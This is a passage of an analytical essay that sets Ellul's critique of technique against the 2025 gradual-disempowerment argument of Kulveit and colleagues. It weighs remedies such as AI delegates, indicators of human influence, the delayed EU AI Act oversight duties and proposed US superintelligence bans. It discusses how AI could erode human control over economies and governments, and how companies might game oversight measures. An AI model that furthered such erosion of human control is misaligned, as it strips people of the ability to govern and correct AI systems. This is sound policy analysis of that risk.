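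Ellul understood competition better than he understood rules. In *The Technological Bluff* he described what happened when France allowed independent local radio in the early 1980s. Some stations wanted to broadcast local news, discussion and culture, but they depended on advertisers, who wanted large audiences. Stations that played rock music attracted those audiences, so most of the cultural stations closed or became like their rivals. By his figures, music and sports stations outnumbered cultural ones ten to one. This is almost exactly the kind of competitive selection that Kulveit and colleagues' argument needs, and it worked without anyone believing that playing rock music was the one best way to run a station.

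Ellul mentioned only that the state gave a little money at the start, but France also set up a fund for non-profit local stations that carry little advertising. For many years it paid for the fund with a tax on broadcast advertising. Every commercial station had to contribute, just as every steamboat owner had to fit a safer boiler. About 700 non-profit stations now receive support. They are small, and most French listeners prefer something else, but the competition Ellul described has not wiped them out.

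Kulveit and colleagues take such rules into account, but they worry that AI could weaken the people who make and enforce them, which earlier techniques did much less. Germany's nuclear exit depended on demonstrators and voters, and on politicians who feared both. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel's party lost power in Baden-Württemberg, a rich industrial state it had governed since the 1950s, and the Greens took over. Her government had strong reason to listen because it needed those voters to stay in office. Ellul's record cannot settle whether a government that needed neither its citizens' work nor their taxes would also listen, because every government in his lifetime needed at least one of the two.

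## Whether the proposed remedies would work

Rules that bind every competitor have worked before, but somebody has to write them, check that people obey and punish those who don't. Ellul thought that any effective resistance would only add to technique. He wrote in *The Technological Society* that "only a technical force can be opposed to a technical force," and one of his examples was the propaganda of Sergei Chakhotin, a Russian biologist who helped Germany's Social Democrats campaign against the Nazis in 1932. Chakhotin believed that reasoned argument could not compete with rallies and swastikas, so he gave his side a symbol of three arrows, which supporters could paint over the swastikas. The Nazis still took power the following January, so technical resistance can fail too.

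By this reasoning, even a remedy that works adds to technique, but the addition is often harmless and can leave people with more influence. In Britain before 1872, voters declared their choice in public, so a landlord could find out how his tenants had voted. The Ballot Act replaced this with official printed papers and screened compartments. The secret ballot is a technique by Ellul's definition, but it weakened the landlord's hold over his tenants. Ellul cared about the growth of technique because he thought technique as a whole did the damage. The 2025 argument is about human influence, so its remedies can succeed even if he was right that they would add to technique.

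### Why Ellul offered no programme

A programme of reform is a method for reaching a stated result, which makes it one more technique in Ellul's sense. The New Atlantis gives two further reasons why he did not offer one. He thought social critics who follow a diagnosis with a list of steps exaggerate people's ability to plan changes to the basic structure of society, and he worried that readers would turn any example he gave into a programme.

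Ellul's advice to individuals was harder to write down. They should first feel how tightly technique constrains them, even if this brings them close to despair, and then act without a plan that promises success. An essay in The New Atlantis illustrates this with his conduct during the Second World War. From a farm near the line between occupied and unoccupied France, he helped people cross with forged identity cards, which he got through an organisation that dealt in them. He had no plan for defeating Germany, and the essay acknowledges that defeating Germany probably did require the Allied invasion.

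Forgery is also a technique. The occupiers controlled movement by checking documents, and the forgers made documents good enough to pass. Ellul was surely right to use forged documents, but in using them he was less strict in practice than his theory suggests.

### Winner's criticism

Langdon Winner had once defended Ellul against careless critics, but in a talk to the Jacques Ellul Society, *Effective Resistance to Technology* (Winner, 2024), he complained that Ellul's writings contain no advice to abandon a particular device or oppose a particular project. He also complained that Ellul never described anything to build instead, whereas opponents of nuclear power had also worked on renewable energy. Winner expected Ellul to offer alternatives, but Ellul turned to Christian faith.

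Winner also compared Ellul with Marx. According to Winner, Marx supplemented *Capital* with shorter works, such as *The Communist Manifesto*, that told readers what to do. The *Manifesto* came out nineteen years before *Capital*, but the contrast is fair because the *Manifesto*'s ten measures include some that a reader could campaign for, such as a progressive income tax and free schooling.

The criticism is slightly overstated. Ellul came close to proposing a programme in the early 1980s, when he put his hopes in small computers and decentralised socialism. Outside his books, he joined his friend Bernard Charbonneau in opposing the French government's plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism. Winner himself concedes that vagueness has an advantage, because a book that discusses no specific devices does not become outdated along with them.

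The New Atlantis had already replied that Ellul withheld solutions on purpose. That explains why he offers none, but a legislator who has to vote on a tax on AI profits still won't learn from Ellul which way to vote.

The philosopher Nolen Gertz makes a better case for Ellul in Commonweal. Gertz thinks Ellul wrote to make people notice that they had come to judge everything by its efficiency, because only then could they decide differently. His essay opens with the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers did more than notice, since after 148 days they won a contract under which studios cannot require a writer to use AI. The contract bound all the major studios, so accepting it put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. But the writers could win it only because the studios still needed them.

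### Four groups of measures

Kulveit and colleagues do propose remedies, although they emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. They divide the work into four groups:

- Measuring human influence. Researchers would track how much of the economy, culture and government AI runs, and look for early signs that losses in one are feeding losses in another.
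- Limiting AI's influence. Laws could require human oversight of critical decisions or restrict AI systems from owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue could subsidise human work in important sectors.
- Strengthening human influence. Proposals include faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests, and markets in which people bet on what a policy would lead to if a government adopted it.
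- Aligning whole social systems. This means working out how an economy or state full of AI systems could keep serving people.

System-wide alignment, the last of the proposed remedies, is still a research question. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a compelling picture of a society that uses very capable AI and leaves people with real influence. Measurement changes nothing until someone acts on it. That leaves limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's, and they expect the limits to serve mostly as stopgaps. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their work, is more pessimistic and calls all the known options horrible.

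In May 2025, one of the two lead authors published *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a list of work he would like others to do (Douglas, 2025). He called red tape "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term". That makes sense if something better arrives in time. But for the theory behind the fourth group, his best guess was that people would have to wait for trustworthy, fairly advanced AI to work it out. In Ellul's terms, this is a clear case of answering technique with technique.

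Douglas also thinks that a civilisation and its people must each be aligned with the other. Democracies need citizens who want constitutions and courts, and he admits that this may sound like brainwashing. Ellul would have classed it as a human technique, like propaganda and career guidance. Lessons about elections do fit children to a system, but whether that harms them depends largely on whether the system will respond to them as adults.

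### AI delegates

An AI delegate might argue with an insurer, compare job offers or answer a government consultation on a person's behalf. Kulveit and colleagues hope that delegates would help people keep up with the competition that is replacing them. Such delegates are the kind of remedy Ellul had in mind.

Suppose a tenant and a landlord dispute a deposit of $1,000, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on AI. If only the landlord spends money, the tenant is certain to lose. If each side spends the amount that is best for it given the other's spending, each spends $250. The tenant then has an even chance of winning, as she would if neither had used AI, but the two have together paid AI companies $500, half the value of the deposit. If the landlord's AI is twice as effective per dollar, each side spends about $222 and the tenant has a one in three chance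 of winning.

The tenant is right to buy the delegate, since she does much worse without it. But it gives her an even chance only if it is as good as the landlord's and stays that good every year.

Douglas's more ambitious proposal is for delegates to negotiate deals, quickly and cheaply, between people who stand to lose from a decision and those who stand to gain. He thinks this would greatly reduce many, though not all, of the dangers from AI. For example, the ten companies that each end up $50,000 poorer when they all automate could have their delegates agree that none will, provided someone enforced the agreement.

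However, bargaining starts from what each side already has. If a company gains $100,000 by dismissing workers who lose $80,000 between them, even a perfect delegate cannot get their jobs back, because the workers would have to offer the company more than the jobs are worth to them. Delegates are useful to people who own or can do something that others want, and gradual disempowerment leaves fewer people in that position.

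### Indicators of disempowerment

Even indicators, which look harmless compared with the other remedies, carry a risk, because technique usually begins with measurement and people adapt to whatever someone measures. In 1997, for example, professional cycling had no test for EPO, a drug that increases the number of red blood cells, so the sport's governing body barred riders from racing if red cells made up more than 50% of their blood. Many riders kept taking the drug and checked that they stayed just under the limit.

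A company could likewise lower its reported proportion of major decisions made by AI by having a manager sign each one. It would have less reason to do this if the figure carried no penalty, but it would also be under less pressure to change.

Remedies may also come too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the losses may be too subtle to detect until people have given up their authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still has no formal definition, even within the narrower field of military AI, and suggests forecasting methods and long-term studies once the concept is clearer.

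The results of an indicator of disempowerment depend on how the term is defined. *Who's in Charge?* does not count the loss of a skill as disempowering if the person still sees the world accurately and acts on her values. Its example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. This is sensible for one traveller on one journey, but the American government runs the Global Positioning System, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Users worldwide depended on a decision in which most of them had no say, and an indicator based on this definition would have recorded no loss.

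The study therefore covers one part of what Kulveit and colleagues want to measure. Another part is who could withdraw or alter a service that people rely on, which researchers could find out with little more than contracts and ownership records.

### An international limit

A treaty that limited AI would need people to inspect data centres, count chips and investigate cheating. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets out what even a national version would involve. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would create a federal agency to monitor advanced AI from development onwards, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would also seek agreements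 with other countries and use export controls to stop anyone from building superintelligence elsewhere.

All of this is technique in Ellul's sense, but the amount of technique matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has about 2,500 staff, fewer than many large hospitals have. Its inspectors need to recognise a weapons programme, which is much easier than running a better one.

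A more serious worry is who controls the enforcers. Douglas asks how much of the problem would be solved by a single world government powerful enough to regulate competition everywhere. He notes that people inside governments also compete, by forming coalitions, flattering their superiors and buying votes. Such a government would also have no foreign rival to fear if it replaced its officials and soldiers with AI and stopped listening to citizens. That would look rather like the worldwide dictatorship Ellul expected. A treaty among separate states avoids this danger but is easier to break.

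### Helping people compete, or ending the competition

Ellul's objection is much stronger against measures that help people compete, such as delegates, than against measures meant to end part of the competition, such as an international limit.

Douglas would like developers to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. This could lengthen the period in which a person working with AI does better than AI alone, which he considers especially valuable. A commenter on his post replied that the best way to make AI more helpful to people is probably to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer. Ellul makes the same objection in different terms. The exchange ended with Douglas answering that he probably gives more weight than the commenter does to AI's effects on society, and thinks it is easier to influence what form very capable AI takes.

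A measure that ends competition is different, because the people it protects no longer have to keep up. If a court limited the tenant and the landlord to spending $20 each on AI, they would still have an even chance, assuming equally good systems, and together they would save $460. The court would need a way to check their spending, so Ellul's objection still applies to enforcement.

Enforcement can fail. Cycling's 50% rule did not end competition in doping, and a urine test for EPO came into use only in 2000. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade limits on AI too. But the contest is then between inspectors and cheats, and everyone else does not have to take part.

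Even a perfectly enforced limit would leave some problems unsolved. Douglas thinks some readers reduced the 2025 paper to a warning about competition and might conclude that ending competition is enough. He gives drugs as a counterexample, since they can make people destroy themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage. AI companions may pose a similar problem, because lonely people might prefer them to each other's company even if a single state-owned supplier had no rivals.

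### Europe postpones its rules

The European Union's AI Act includes a limit of the kind Kulveit and colleagues recommend. Among other duties, it requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before then, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI inside products such as medical devices and toys, companies have until 2 August 2028.

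Some effects of the delay will last longer than sixteen months. The act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. In November 2027, a company could start selling software that sorts job applications, and employers might use it for years without these safeguards.

Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the official aims as simplifying the rules, reducing the regulatory burden and responding to acknowledged problems of implementation. One problem was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would help companies show they complied. As Ellul would have predicted, a law meant to control a technique had to wait for technicians to finish the standards.

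However, the amendment kept the duties of companies that make general-purpose models and most of the rules on transparency. It gave the EU's AI Office the power to carry out inspections and impose recurring fines. It also banned AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

Legislators postponed expensive duties that affected many businesses, but acted within months against products that almost no respectable business needs. This fits the claim that limits weaken where they sacrifice the most value. However, it is only one case, and the unfinished standards were a real obstacle. A second postponement in 2027, with the standards ready, would be much stronger evidence.

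### A ban on AI that builds better AI

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has traits the bill would outlaw. The bill covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This breadth is partly an advantage against gradual disempowerment, because AI can replace people if it is about as good as they are and costs less. But narrow systems that each take over one kind of job might escape the ban.

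In November 2026, according to Reason, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Of the measures under discussion, it targets self-augmentation most directly.

Requiring people to do the research themselves could gain a fair amount of time. If AI lets a company do three years' worth of research in one, advances that take two years with AI would take six without it. The four extra years would be enough for both of Europe's postponed deadlines to pass.

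Legislators would have to decide where self-improvement starts, which is difficult when people and AI share the work. Anthropic, for example, estimates that Claude leads 26% of its AI research. A ban on all AI assistance would outlaw much of what the company's engineers do every day. If the ban covered only research that AI leads, companies could evade it by naming an employee as the head of each project. Limiting the computing power that a company may use for such research might work better, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a person or an AI led the work.

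Competitive selection would continue with the AI systems already on sale, even if research were restricted. A tax on AI would weaken the reason to replace people but would mostly not affect research, so the two measures would work better together than separately.

Neither would bind foreign companies. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that the broader bill came amid calls from both industry and government for a pause in the most advanced development. Companies and countries that would gladly slow down together may be unwilling to do so alone. If Congress passed the narrower ban before other governments had agreed to one, American developers would soon ask for exemptions, citing competition from China.
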